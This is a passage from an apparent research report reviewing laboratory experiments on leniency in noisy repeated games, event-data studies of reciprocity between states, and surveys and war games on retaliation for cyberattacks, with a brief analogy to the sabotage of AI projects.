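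The next table covers the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated each strategy's share by finding the mix of strategies that best fitted the players' choices.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
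| Players who always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Players who use tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Highest-earning strategy in use | Always defect | Defect forever after two rounds in a row with a defection | Answer two defections in a row with two | Tit-for-two-tats |

In the treatments with errors where cooperation was an equilibrium, players did not retaliate after the first defection 63 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Few used tit-for-tat, and there was no sign that anyone used Pavlov.

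At a ratio of 4, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats earned an expected 29.7 points per game, only slightly more than tit-for-tat's 29.0. The games were short and most partners were lenient, which probably kept tit-for-tat players out of long feuds. Unforgiving players earned much less: 24.0 points if they defected forever after a single defection, and 21.0 if they always defected.

Leniency also made up for moderate noise. At a ratio of 4, cooperation was 78 percent without errors and 82 percent when the computer reversed one move in 16, a difference that was not statistically significant. It fell to 59 percent when the computer reversed one move in eight.

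Camerer and colleagues (2016) successfully replicated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues as part of a project on the reliability of laboratory economics. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, so the replication supports the main result more than the estimated share of each strategy.

### When players can see intentions

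If people forgive because they can't tell accidents from attacks, better information should change how they retaliate. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) kept the error rate at one in eight but showed players both the move their partner chose and the move the computer carried out. The table compares overall cooperation in these games with the earlier results and with error-free games.

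| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intentions, cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors, although accidents were as common as before. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, 82 percent of replies matched the intention. Players could excuse accidents and still punish deliberate defection. They also had less need to give partners the benefit of the doubt. At a ratio of 4, the share who cooperated after a first defection fell from 66 to 55 percent.

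Making intentions visible also removed the advantage of constant defection. At a ratio of 1.5 with hidden intentions, constant defection earned an expected 3.7 points per game, compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat. With visible intentions, constant defection earned 4.1, compared with 5.5 for a version of tit-for-tat that copied the partner's intended move.

At the lower ratio, about 15 percent of players still punished accidents, using a strategy that counted accidental defections as real ones. At the higher ratio, about 19 percent were unusually tolerant and forgave partners who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

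These gains are probably an upper limit on what better attribution could achieve between states. The computer's information was free, immediate and always correct, and both players knew that they both had it. Investigators who trace malicious code to a rival may still not know whether the rival meant it to spread. Each player also had only one possible culprit, so the experiment did not test misidentification.

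### Public and private signals

Both of these experiments used implementation errors. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied perception errors with 206 participants at New York University. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.9. In one treatment, players saw their partner's actual move. In the other two, they saw a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. With public monitoring, both players saw both signals. With private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the other's move, so neither knew when the other had seen a wrong signal.

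| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring | Private monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Players still cooperated under private misperception, although it can cause permanent conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The experiment was more favourable to peace than the model because players knew the exact error rate and each other's payoffs, and had a reason to care about future rounds, which the model's players ignore. Even so, players who had defected were less likely to return to cooperation with private signals than with public ones, as the theory would suggest. The difference in overall cooperation was not statistically significant.

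Players adapted their strategies to the quality of their information. Lenient strategies made up about 33 percent of all strategies with perfect monitoring, 48 percent with public monitoring and 51 percent with private monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes reduce the damage from noise.

With private signals, about a fifth of players appear to have kept a running score. The score starts at zero, rises by one after a cooperative signal and falls by one after a hostile signal, within limits of +2 and −2. The player defects only when the score is below zero. A partner with a score of +2 can therefore produce two hostile signals in a row without provoking retaliation, but a new partner provokes it with one. A government could follow a rule like this more easily than one that requires it to forgive at random.

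### Retaliation on weak evidence

Players who want to deter defection need to react more strongly to evidence of it when that evidence is less reliable. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) tested whether people do this in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. They recruited 224 students at the University of Tokyo and gave half of them private signals that were 90 percent accurate and the other half signals that were 70 percent accurate. After each round, the game continued with probability 29/30, and the benefit of cooperation was 5.5 times its cost.

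The threat of retaliation deters defection only if defecting makes the partner sufficiently more likely to defect in the next round. With these payoffs, the increase must be at least 1/(5.5 × 29/30), or about 19 percentage points. The last three rows of the table show the increase calculated from the observed cooperation rates, assuming that players responded only to the latest signal.

| | 90% accurate signals | 70% accurate signals |
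|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 85% | 60% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Chance of facing defection after cooperating | 11% | 36% |
| Chance of facing defection after defecting | 40% | 48% |
| Increase caused by defecting | 29 points | 12 points |

Deterrence was stronger than necessary when signals were accurate and too weak when they were inaccurate. As accuracy fell, the gap between cooperation after good and bad signals shrank from about 37 to 29 points. It would have had to double, from about 24 to 47 points, to keep the increase at 19 points.

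Players with poor information became more hostile, largely toward partners who had done nothing wrong. They defected after 27 percent of good signals, compared with 8 percent in the other group. A cooperative player was therefore more than three times as likely to face defection, while a defector was only slightly more likely to. Indiscriminate retaliation causes the same problem in the attribution models.

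Kayaba and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 to 80 percent of their subjects used some form of generous tit-for-tat. This conflicts with earlier findings that people wait for repeated defections before they retaliate. Kayaba and colleagues think the earlier studies considered too few strategies with random replies. But Fudenberg and colleagues tested for random forgiveness and found it explained less than half of the leniency in their data. Private signals alone cannot explain the conflict, since Aoyagi and colleagues used them too. The disagreement matters because a rival can exploit a predictable second chance more easily than a random one.

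### Generosity and trust

Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, studied errors that could only make a partner look worse, whereas errors in the experiments above could help as well as harm. In their first study, 204 participants in Amsterdam took turns delivering parcels in a virtual city with a partner that was really a computer program. Each second on the road earned the deliverer €0.60 in hypothetical money and cost the sender €1.40, so a fast delivery was the cooperative choice. In some groups, roadblocks delayed the partner by seven seconds in two or four of the eight rounds. Participants knew that roadblocks were possible but saw only how long their parcel took.

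The delays significantly reduced participants' trust in the partner and how moral they thought it was, but had no significant overall effect on how fast they delivered parcels themselves. Trust can therefore decline before behaviour changes. If governments react similarly, a rival's continued restraint is weak evidence that it still trusts the other side.

In a second study, Klapwijk and Van Lange compared tit-for-tat with a stingy partner, who gave slightly less than it received, and a generous one, who gave slightly more. The generous partner coped better with noise than tit-for-tat did. They argue that generosity shows trust, which makes the other person more likely to treat the next delay as an accident. By this account, generosity not only ends a chain of retaliation, as forgiveness does in generous tit-for-tat, but also makes the other side less likely to start a new one. However, the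 partner was a program that would never exploit the trust it gained.

### Why equal replies can grow

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) tested six pairs of participants to measure directly whether people hit back harder than they were hit, which a prisoner's dilemma with two moves cannot show. Each participant rested a finger in a moulded support beneath a lever with a force sensor. A motor first pressed on one participant's finger, and the two then took turns pressing on each other's. According to BrainFacts' *Smart Moves*, the experimenters separately told both participants to apply the same force they had just felt.

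The force grew by nearly 40 percent per turn on average. If each push is 1.4 times as strong as the last, the fifth reply is more than five times as strong as the original push. The proposed cause is that the brain predicts and partly cancels the sensations produced by the body's own movements, so a push feels weaker to the person making it than to the person receiving it. Each participant pressed harder to make the two pushes feel equal, and could honestly say that the other had pushed harder.

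Governments learn about damage from reports, so this sensory mechanism does not apply to them. A similar imbalance could still arise if a government judges its own attack by what it meant to do and its rival's attack by the harm done. The finger experiment cannot show what a government's response ratio would be.

### From students to states

These experiments give good evidence that people become more lenient when they know accidents are possible, and that they cooperate more when they can see each other's intentions. After the main games, Fudenberg and colleagues had players divide money with a stranger. Players who gave more were no more likely to have left a first defection unpunished, so players seem to have been lenient to earn more rather than out of kindness. A government with no goodwill towards its rival could have the same motive, which makes it more plausible that the leniency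 would carry over to governments.

The level of leniency is much less likely to carry over. At a ratio of 4, a partner's defection cost a player 8 points, or about 27 cents. Players took an average of 1.3 seconds to decide, and even the lowest earner left with $14. With so little at stake, a first offence is easy to ignore. A state that might lose a war or a decisive technological lead after one unanswered attack would find it much riskier to wait for a second. Higher stakes could also make leaders examine the evidence more carefully, so small-stakes experiments do not show whether governments would be more or less forgiving overall.

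Players also knew exactly how often errors occurred, whereas governments have to estimate how often their intelligence raises false alarms. A government that thinks its intelligence is nearly perfect has little reason to excuse a first offence. Cabinets also decide as groups and may face voters or generals who want revenge.

People do not always learn from experience that cooperation earns more. Fudenberg's players had about eleven games to learn, each with a new partner. At a ratio of 4, 16 percent of them still defected in more than 85 percent of all rounds, although constant defection earned far less than conditional cooperation. Because they almost never cooperated, they had little chance to discover that it would earn them more. A government that always retaliates against the same rival has even fewer chances to learn whether restraint would work.

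## Event data on reciprocity between states

Researchers use event data, compiled mostly from news reports, to study how governments retaliate outside the laboratory, where the stakes are much higher.

### How event data are made

Schrodt, Gerner and colleagues, who developed software for coding news reports, describe event data as codes that record interactions between international actors. Each record has a date, an actor, a target and a type of act. If a news agency reports that state A has denounced state B, the coder enters A as the actor, B as the target and the code for denunciation as the type of act.

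Two collections of event data dominated early research. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) covers 1948 to 1978 and gives each type of act a weight. The World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) covers a longer period but only sorts acts into categories. In 1992 the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published weights for the WEIS categories, from −10 for a military attack to 8.3 for military assistance. Researchers add up the weights of everything state A did to state B in a day, week or month, and do the same for B's acts toward A.

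These sums can mislead. A denunciation has a weight of −3.4, so three of them count for slightly more than one military attack. A raid and a large aid package in the same month nearly cancel out. Some researchers therefore measure cooperation and conflict separately. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, describe a 1982 study by Michael Ward that did this and found that the superpowers answered cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility.

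People coded the early collections by hand. Software later made it practical to code far more reports and to build weekly or daily series. But a program can only code what journalists report, and journalists cover some countries and some kinds of violence more than others.

### What a vector autoregression measures

Most of the studies below use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each side's behaviour from the recent behaviour of both. In a simple version with two rivals, let x be A's hostility towards B in a given week and y be B's hostility towards A:

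xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + shock

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.2xₜ₋₁ + shock.

The 0.5 measures inertia, the share of last week's hostility that a state keeps up whatever its rival does. The 0.2 measures its response to the rival. A positive number means the state reciprocates, while a negative one means it becomes more cooperative after hostility and more hostile after cooperation, which researchers call an inverse response. The shock covers everything else, including accidents and false alarms.

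Researchers often test for reciprocity using Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. State B's behaviour "Granger-causes" state A's if B's past actions and A's own past together predict A's behaviour better than A's past alone. This doesn't prove that B's actions caused A's, because an event such as a ceasefire or an election could affect both states, A slightly later than B.

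The next table traces the effect of one unit of extra hostility by A in the example.

| Weeks after the shock | A's extra hostility | B's extra hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total over all weeks | 2.38 | 0.95 |

Over the whole exchange, B's response ratio is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, meaning B's total is 0.4 times A's. This is twice the weekly figure of 0.2 because inertia prolongs each reply. As in Richardson's equations, the exchange dies out if the product of the two sides' ratios is below 1, and here it is 0.16.

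If both sides had inertia of 0.8 and still responded to only a fifth of the other's hostility from the week before, their ratios would be 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the effect of a single shock would never disappear. Governments that are slow to change course can therefore get into a long exchange even when their weekly responses are weak.

### The United States, the Soviet Union and China

Jervis's spiral model predicts that a state will answer hostility with more hostility, while his deterrence model predicts restraint. Testing them with event data is somewhat unfair to the deterrence model, because an attack that a threat prevented leaves no event to code.

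Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. All three reciprocated, and none became more cooperative after receiving hostility. Their *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991) describes great-power behaviour as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity.

The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union, but over the four decades it became less consistent and the Soviet Union became more consistent. States responded less often to relations involving a third state. In the clearest case, the Soviet Union and China grew more hostile to each other as their relations with the United States improved.

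Goldstein and Freeman also examined six cooperative initiatives, including Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985. They concluded that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back", and recommended combining such initiatives with reciprocity. They believed the three powers had moved too far towards cooperation to return to major hostility. That forecast looks much too optimistic now that American relations with both Russia and China have declined.

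Some researchers found little reciprocity in the same rivalries. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward concluded in 1990 that each power's behaviour depended mainly on its own past behaviour and hardly at all on its rival's latest moves. In Rajmaira and Ward's account, crises were temporary departures from a normal level of conflict. Rajmaira later found a similar pattern between India and Pakistan, whose long-term expectations of each other mattered more than their latest exchange.

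Both results imply that hostility usually declines after a crisis, but their explanations differ. The difference matters more for a government that wants to end a feud, because a rival that reciprocates quickly should soon respond to a conciliatory gesture, while one that mostly follows routine may not respond for months. The government could wrongly interpret that delay as hostility.

States also tolerate some hostility. James Lebovic's study of the superpowers, as Crescenzi and colleagues report it, estimated how much conflict each would tolerate before it stopped cooperating. The United States tolerated more than the Soviet Union, and both tolerated more when the conflict followed cooperation. This resembles the behavior of the laboratory players who excused a first defection, though a government may also leave a hostile act unanswered because it has no good way to respond.

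### Bargaining in crises

Averages over decades may reveal little about how governments behave when war is close. The political scientist Russell Leng studied this behavior by coding the moves in individual crises. He found that states usually reciprocated both coercion and cooperation, but reciprocated coercion more strongly.

This asymmetry makes it harder for rivals to recover from an error. If a false alarm leads one state to threaten another, the other will probably respond with a threat, while an equally large concession will draw a smaller concession. A state that wants to restore the earlier relationship may therefore have to make a concession larger than its original threat.

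Leng and Hugh Wheeler also studied bullying, in which a state keeps raising its threats until the other side gives in. They concluded in 1979 that a state facing a bully had the best chance of avoiding both war and diplomatic defeat if it matched the bully's moves. Leng's later work adds that, for this to work, the state has to combine firmness with flexibility and say clearly what it intends.

Paul Huth reached a similar conclusion in 1988 about deterring attacks, according to Crescenzi and colleagues. Huth favoured a "firm-but-flexible" approach, in which the defender resists demands, offers a compromise that the attacker can reciprocate, and responds with no more hostility than the attacker has already shown. In the reply model, this keeps the response ratio at or below 1, while a bully aims to keep the ratio above 1.

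But states do not choose these strategies at random. A government may bully when it already expects to fight, or match its rival's moves when it thinks a compromise is likely. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the crises rather than the strategies.

Leng also found that, among states of similar strength, leaders who had succeeded in one crisis tended to repeat their strategy in the next, while those who had failed tended to become more coercive. Because of this learning, two rivals could respond moderately within each crisis and still become more dangerous from one crisis to the next.

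Paul Hensel and Paul Diehl found in 1994 that states were less likely to respond to a threat with military action when the stakes were low, the threat had not involved force, or they were much weaker than their opponent. They were more likely to respond this way if they had fought that opponent before or faced civil conflict at home. A misattributed attack is therefore most dangerous between old enemies, who are also most likely to blame each other.

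### Bosnia and the Middle East

Pressure had more varied effects in the Bosnian war. *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (Goldstein and Pevehouse, 1997) analysed weekly machine-coded data from 1992 to 1995 and found both reciprocal and inverse responses. The Serb forces and the international community reciprocated each other's behaviour. The international community also became more hostile towards the Serb forces when they attacked the Bosnian government.

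The inverse responses may mean that pressure sometimes drew concessions, which would count against a simple spiral model, or that states sometimes took advantage of goodwill. A standard vector autoregression represents both patterns with a single negative number. To distinguish them, researchers would have to estimate responses to hostility and cooperation separately.

In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) applied the same method to 12 pairs of states and other groups in two periods, 1979–90 and 1991–95. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with sustained conflict and in most of the others. Significant responses to American actions were rare, but exceptions included Iraq and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

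Reciprocity did not predict whether relations would improve or get worse in the long run. Pairs that became more cooperative showed either reciprocity or a response to American actions, but so did many pairs that did not. This fits the tit-for-tat models, in which copying can sustain either peace or conflict, so evidence of reciprocity does not show that two states are in a spiral.

### The dispute over Israeli and Palestinian retaliation

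Researchers disagree most sharply about who responds to whom in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) analyzed daily deaths from September 2000 to January 2005, during the Palestinian uprising called the Second Intifada. Palestinian violence helped predict later Israeli violence, but the reverse was not true. The result held when they recorded only whether anyone died, changed the time lags, or grouped the data into longer periods. They concluded that the two sides were not in a tit-for-tat cycle.

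Deaths are an incomplete measure of retaliation, though. In a column for VoxEU, the two economists listed non-lethal violence among the factors they still intended to study. Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher included it in *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2010), which used a larger dataset. They confirmed that Israelis killed more Palestinians after Palestinians killed Israelis, and found that Palestinians fired more rockets after Israelis killed Palestinians.

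| | Jaeger and Paserman | Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher |
|---|---|---|
| **Palestinian violence counted** | Israeli deaths | Israeli deaths and rocket fire |
| **Israeli response to Palestinian violence** | Yes | Yes |
| **Palestinian response to Israeli violence** | None found | More rockets, and a higher chance of Israeli deaths |

Measuring retaliation by deaths instead of rockets fired can hide much of it. Suppose that each rocket has a 2 percent chance of killing someone and that Palestinians fire 10 more rockets than usual after an Israeli strike. The chance that none of the extra rockets kills anyone is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Most replies would then not appear in the death count, although the people under fire would know that the other side had retaliated.

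The deadlier side's replies are easier to detect in such data, so the weaker side can look as if it attacks regardless of what its opponent does. This also affects how each side sees the conflict. Israelis who judge Palestinian behaviour by rare deadly attacks may see those attacks as random, while Palestinians may see rockets as a response to particular killings.

In the larger dataset, Israeli violence raised the probability that Palestinians would kill at least one Israeli, but not the number they killed. A few attacks with many victims account for much of the Israeli death toll, and these attacks are hard to predict. The number of deaths is therefore a noisier measure of the intention to retaliate than whether a deadly attack occurred.

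Critics led by Golan objected that the usual level of violence changed over time (the data were nonstationary), which can create false evidence of retaliation. If both sides were more violent in 2002 than in 2007, a violent week by one side would usually be followed by a violent week by the other even if neither was responding. In *Reply to Golan et al*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher answered that they had included a separate term for each year, which removes differences between years. They had divided the data by calendar year instead of by political events to avoid picking the dates themselves.

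The reply controls for slow changes better than for short ones, because a term for each year cannot remove the effect of a two-month offensive during which both sides fight more. Still, rocket fire after killings is direct evidence of a kind of response that the earlier study could not have detected, so the case for retaliation by both sides is stronger than the case for retaliation by one.

Event data are also hard to interpret when one side responds to the other within the same time period. If Israel responds to an attack on the day it happens, daily totals contain both acts but not their order, so the researcher has to assume which came first. *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility* (Brandt, Colaresi and Freeman, 2008) presents four models of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict based on rival theories about public opinion. The models differ in which variables can affect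 each other within a single period.

None of these results shows who is to blame. Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back* points out that the Allies spent the second half of World War II attacking, even though the Axis had started the war. Daily data could show that the Allies attacked without provocation on a particular day, but not why they were at war.

### Cyberattacks that go unanswered

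Cyber conflict resembles the sabotage of AI projects more than rocket fire does, but the data are newer and thinner. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness's 2014 dataset records cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries between states from 2001 to 2011, and most incidents were limited in severity. The low count is weak evidence of restraint because it leaves out operations that the victim never noticed or never disclosed.

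Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, objected that existing datasets favoured large attacks over the much more common small ones. They collected 1,841 mostly low-level cyberattacks by both sides in the war in Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016. They also used machine learning and keyword lists to identify 26,289 acts of physical violence in reports from 17 sources. To reduce false reports, they included only events that more than one source reported.

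Their main analysis covers the heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015, and allows for holidays, elections and ceasefires.

| Increase in | Response by the other side |
|---|---|
| Government fighting | Rebel fighting rises at once |
| Rebel fighting | Government fighting rises and peaks after about two days |
| Pro-Ukrainian cyberattacks | No clear change in pro-rebel cyberattacks |
| Pro-rebel cyberattacks | No clear change in pro-Ukrainian cyberattacks |
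| Cyberattacks by either side | No systematic change in the level of fighting |

Reciprocity was clear on the battlefield but absent online, and even on the battlefield it explained only a small part of what each side did. After 30 days, unexpected changes in rebel attacks accounted for 7 percent of the variation in government operations, and unexpected changes in government operations accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel attacks. Each side's own earlier activity and other events explained much more.

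Kostyuk and Zhukov did a similar analysis of 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria's civil war, and also found that the timing of cyberattacks was unrelated to the fighting. They conclude that each group of hackers operated in its own "bubble".

The interviews that accompany the data suggest a more complicated picture. Eugene Dokukin, who leads the volunteer group Ukrainian Cyber Forces, said he founded it in March 2014 in response to Russian cyberattacks. The group's attacks appear in the data only from that May, after new volunteers had joined. Dokukin also vowed to keep attacking every day until the rebels laid down their arms.

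Pro-Ukrainian hackers carried out two to four attacks a day after a ceasefire in September 2014, although pro-Russian attacks had declined since the summer. This campaign was retaliation in the ordinary sense, but a model of daily responses will miss it because the reply came months after the provocation and then continued at a steady rate. A null result from such a model is therefore stronger evidence against quick retaliation than against slow retaliation.

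Sabotage could be especially slow because a serious attack may require months of studying the target's system and writing code to exploit its weaknesses. A state might also hold back because an attack would expose access it uses for spying, as some of the experts interviewed suggested about Russia. In either case, the lack of a quick reply would be weak evidence that the victim did not mean to respond.

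Kostyuk and Zhukov also excluded several long-running espionage and malware campaigns because their method requires day-to-day variation in intensity, which these campaigns lacked. The most prolonged covert operations, which may matter most to AI laboratories, also lack this variation.

CybelAngel's *Russia-Ukraine*, a report by a security company, counts 2,824 cyberattacks on Ukraine and 820 on Russia between January 2024 and December 2025, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. These totals don't show who responded to whom. Ukraine could be answering roughly every third attack, or the two campaigns could be independent. The report also counts a brief website outage the same as a destructive attack.

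Measuring disruption directly, for example through internet outages, could help reveal attacks that nobody has reported. In a 2023 talk at the Blavatnik School of Government, Kostyuk presented research that combines outage data with data on violent incidents. However, outages may also come from shelling or power cuts, and they do not identify the attacker.

### Are replies smaller than the acts they answer?

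The available estimates suggest that states' responses are usually weak enough for hostilities to die down, at least on average. Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, found weak responses and strong inertia between the United States and China. Crescenzi and colleagues summarise this as states returning "less than a tit for a tat". In Ukraine, the extra fighting that followed an unexpected attack faded to zero. Even Rajmaira and Ward, who found no short-term reciprocity, found that relations returned to a normal level after a crisis.

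Weak responses can still deter. Goldstein used a formal model to show that partial reciprocity can support cooperation almost as well as full reciprocity when states care enough about the future. A small but repeated penalty can deter a government that expects to last, while deterring one that expects to fall soon may take a larger response. If this applies to sabotage, a response smaller than the attack could deter a stable rival.

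But part of the evidence for low ratios comes from the method. Researchers usually fit vector autoregressions to series that keep returning to a normal level. When both sides respond in kind, such a series can occur only if the product of their response ratios is below 1. A rivalry whose hostility grew without limit would end in war or collapse, so it would not provide decades of stable data.

The choice of scale affects this product less than it affects each ratio. If researchers doubled the weight of every act by A, B's replies would appear half as strong relative to A's acts and A's replies would appear twice as strong relative to B's, so the product would stay the same. Changing the weight of only some acts, such as denunciations, could still change it.

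An average ratio below 1 can also hide crises in which replies grow. Suppose two rivals have a ratio of 0.5 in ordinary weeks and 1.3 in crises, which make up 5 percent of the time. Their average is 0.54. Leng's finding that states return coercion more strongly than cooperation makes such a difference between ordinary weeks and crises plausible.

Random reporting errors make states' responses to each other look weaker than they are. In a simple regression, if such errors account for half the variation in measured hostility, the estimated response is half its true size. Events that affect both sides, such as a failed peace conference, make responses look stronger unless researchers control for them.

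Covert acts distort event data in a different way. A state that secretly retaliates for a public attack appears restrained in the data, while one that publicly retaliates for a secret attack appears to have attacked unprovoked. Misattribution is also hard to detect, because a government's mistaken accusation is coded as an event when journalists repeat it. Kostyuk and Zhukov marked attacks as disputed unless someone had claimed responsibility, but few datasets make that distinction.

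In the hypothetical case, event data would omit A's failed training run and the two secret attacks that followed it. If B's government then denounced A in public, the conflict would appear to begin with B.

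## War games, surveys and language-model simulations

Event data from Ukraine cannot show whether cyberattacks went unanswered because people find them less provoking or because replies take longer. Researchers can test the first explanation by asking people how they would respond to a hypothetical attack and changing one detail at a time.

### Cyberattacks and physical attacks that do the same damage

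The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and summarised the results for Good Authority. Each respondent read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure, with more or less severe damage. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent were willing to retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was an airstrike and 62 percent if it was nuclear.

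Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may see cyberattacks as different, partly because the culprit is harder to identify. If doubts about the culprit explain much of the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks, the public might be less restrained once investigators have firmly traced an attack.

Most people also seem to prefer replying in kind. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported answering cyberattacks with cyberattacks. This is reassuring because exchanges can escalate when the two sides rank the severity of different kinds of attack differently, and replying in kind avoids that problem.

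Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets read about an armed or cyber attack in Somalia that had killed or injured four US soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. After a cyberattack, 41 percent of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack.

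Part of this difference comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted a reply as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from a proxy to the state behind it, so a cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had no way to escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' answers with what random choice would produce. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The cadets' choices explain some of the difference, but probably much less than a reader would infer from the headline figures.

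Fewer cadets favored the harshest replies when Iran could deny responsibility. After an attack by the Iranian army, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran. After an attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of that group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Using a proxy can protect a state from retaliation even when most people believe it was involved.

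Only 12 percent of the cadets answered an armed attack with a cyber operation, while a third answered a cyberattack with physical force. Cyber operations therefore gave the cadets less of an "offramp" from escalation than *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) had concluded from simulations and surveys.

### How certain people want to be

In the inspection game, a defender retaliates only if it is sure enough that an attack was real. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, by Jardine, Porter and Shandler, looked for a similar threshold among 2,025 Americans. Respondents chose between scenarios that differed in features such as the suspected attacker, the certainty of attribution, the means of retaliation and the risk that the conflict would escalate. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources are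 70 percent certain that China carried out one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain carried out another.

Support for retaliation fell as certainty about who attacked fell, but the effect depended on which country was the suspect. Equally certain intelligence about two suspects gives no reason to treat them differently, so respondents may have distrusted the stated figure or cared more about punishing some countries than others. Demanding less proof against an old enemy would make misattribution between long-standing rivals even more dangerous.

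Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the weapon, the damage, the certainty of attribution and the time it took. They found that certainty and timing together influenced support for retaliation more than any other factor. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack. This conflicts with earlier surveys they cite, in which people supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint after election interference.

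These surveys support the attribution models' assumption that people respond to the quality of the evidence. They are weaker evidence of how much proof a government would demand, because the researchers told respondents how certain the attribution was, and respondents had no reason to fear retaliation themselves. A cabinet has to judge whether its intelligence service's estimate is reliable.

### A war game for invented cabinets

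Groups may decide differently from individuals. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players form 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear power. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invades and readies its nuclear forces.

Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyberattack that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told some teams that the rival had the same ability against them, a "vulnerability". The descriptions of the two were almost identical.

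| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Nuclear use, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear use, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

With fewer than 30 teams in a typical group, the differences in nuclear alert could easily be due to chance. The result on nuclear use is stronger, although it rests on only about nine teams. Roughly half of all teams had an exploit, and if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in that half is about 1 in 500.

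The teams with only a vulnerability had the most reason to strike first out of fear, as in the spiral model, yet none used nuclear weapons. In these teams, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

Confidence led players to more dangerous choices than fear did. In the second scenario, more than 80 percent of teams with an exploit used it, and over 30 percent of teams without one still included one in their plans. Many teams combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Players often considered the exploit a mild option because it was covert, but its target could easily have seen it as the start of a nuclear attack.

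Some vulnerable teams also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating retaliation or delegating it to junior commanders. One team told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. Under that order, commanders who mistook a software fault for sabotage could start a nuclear war.

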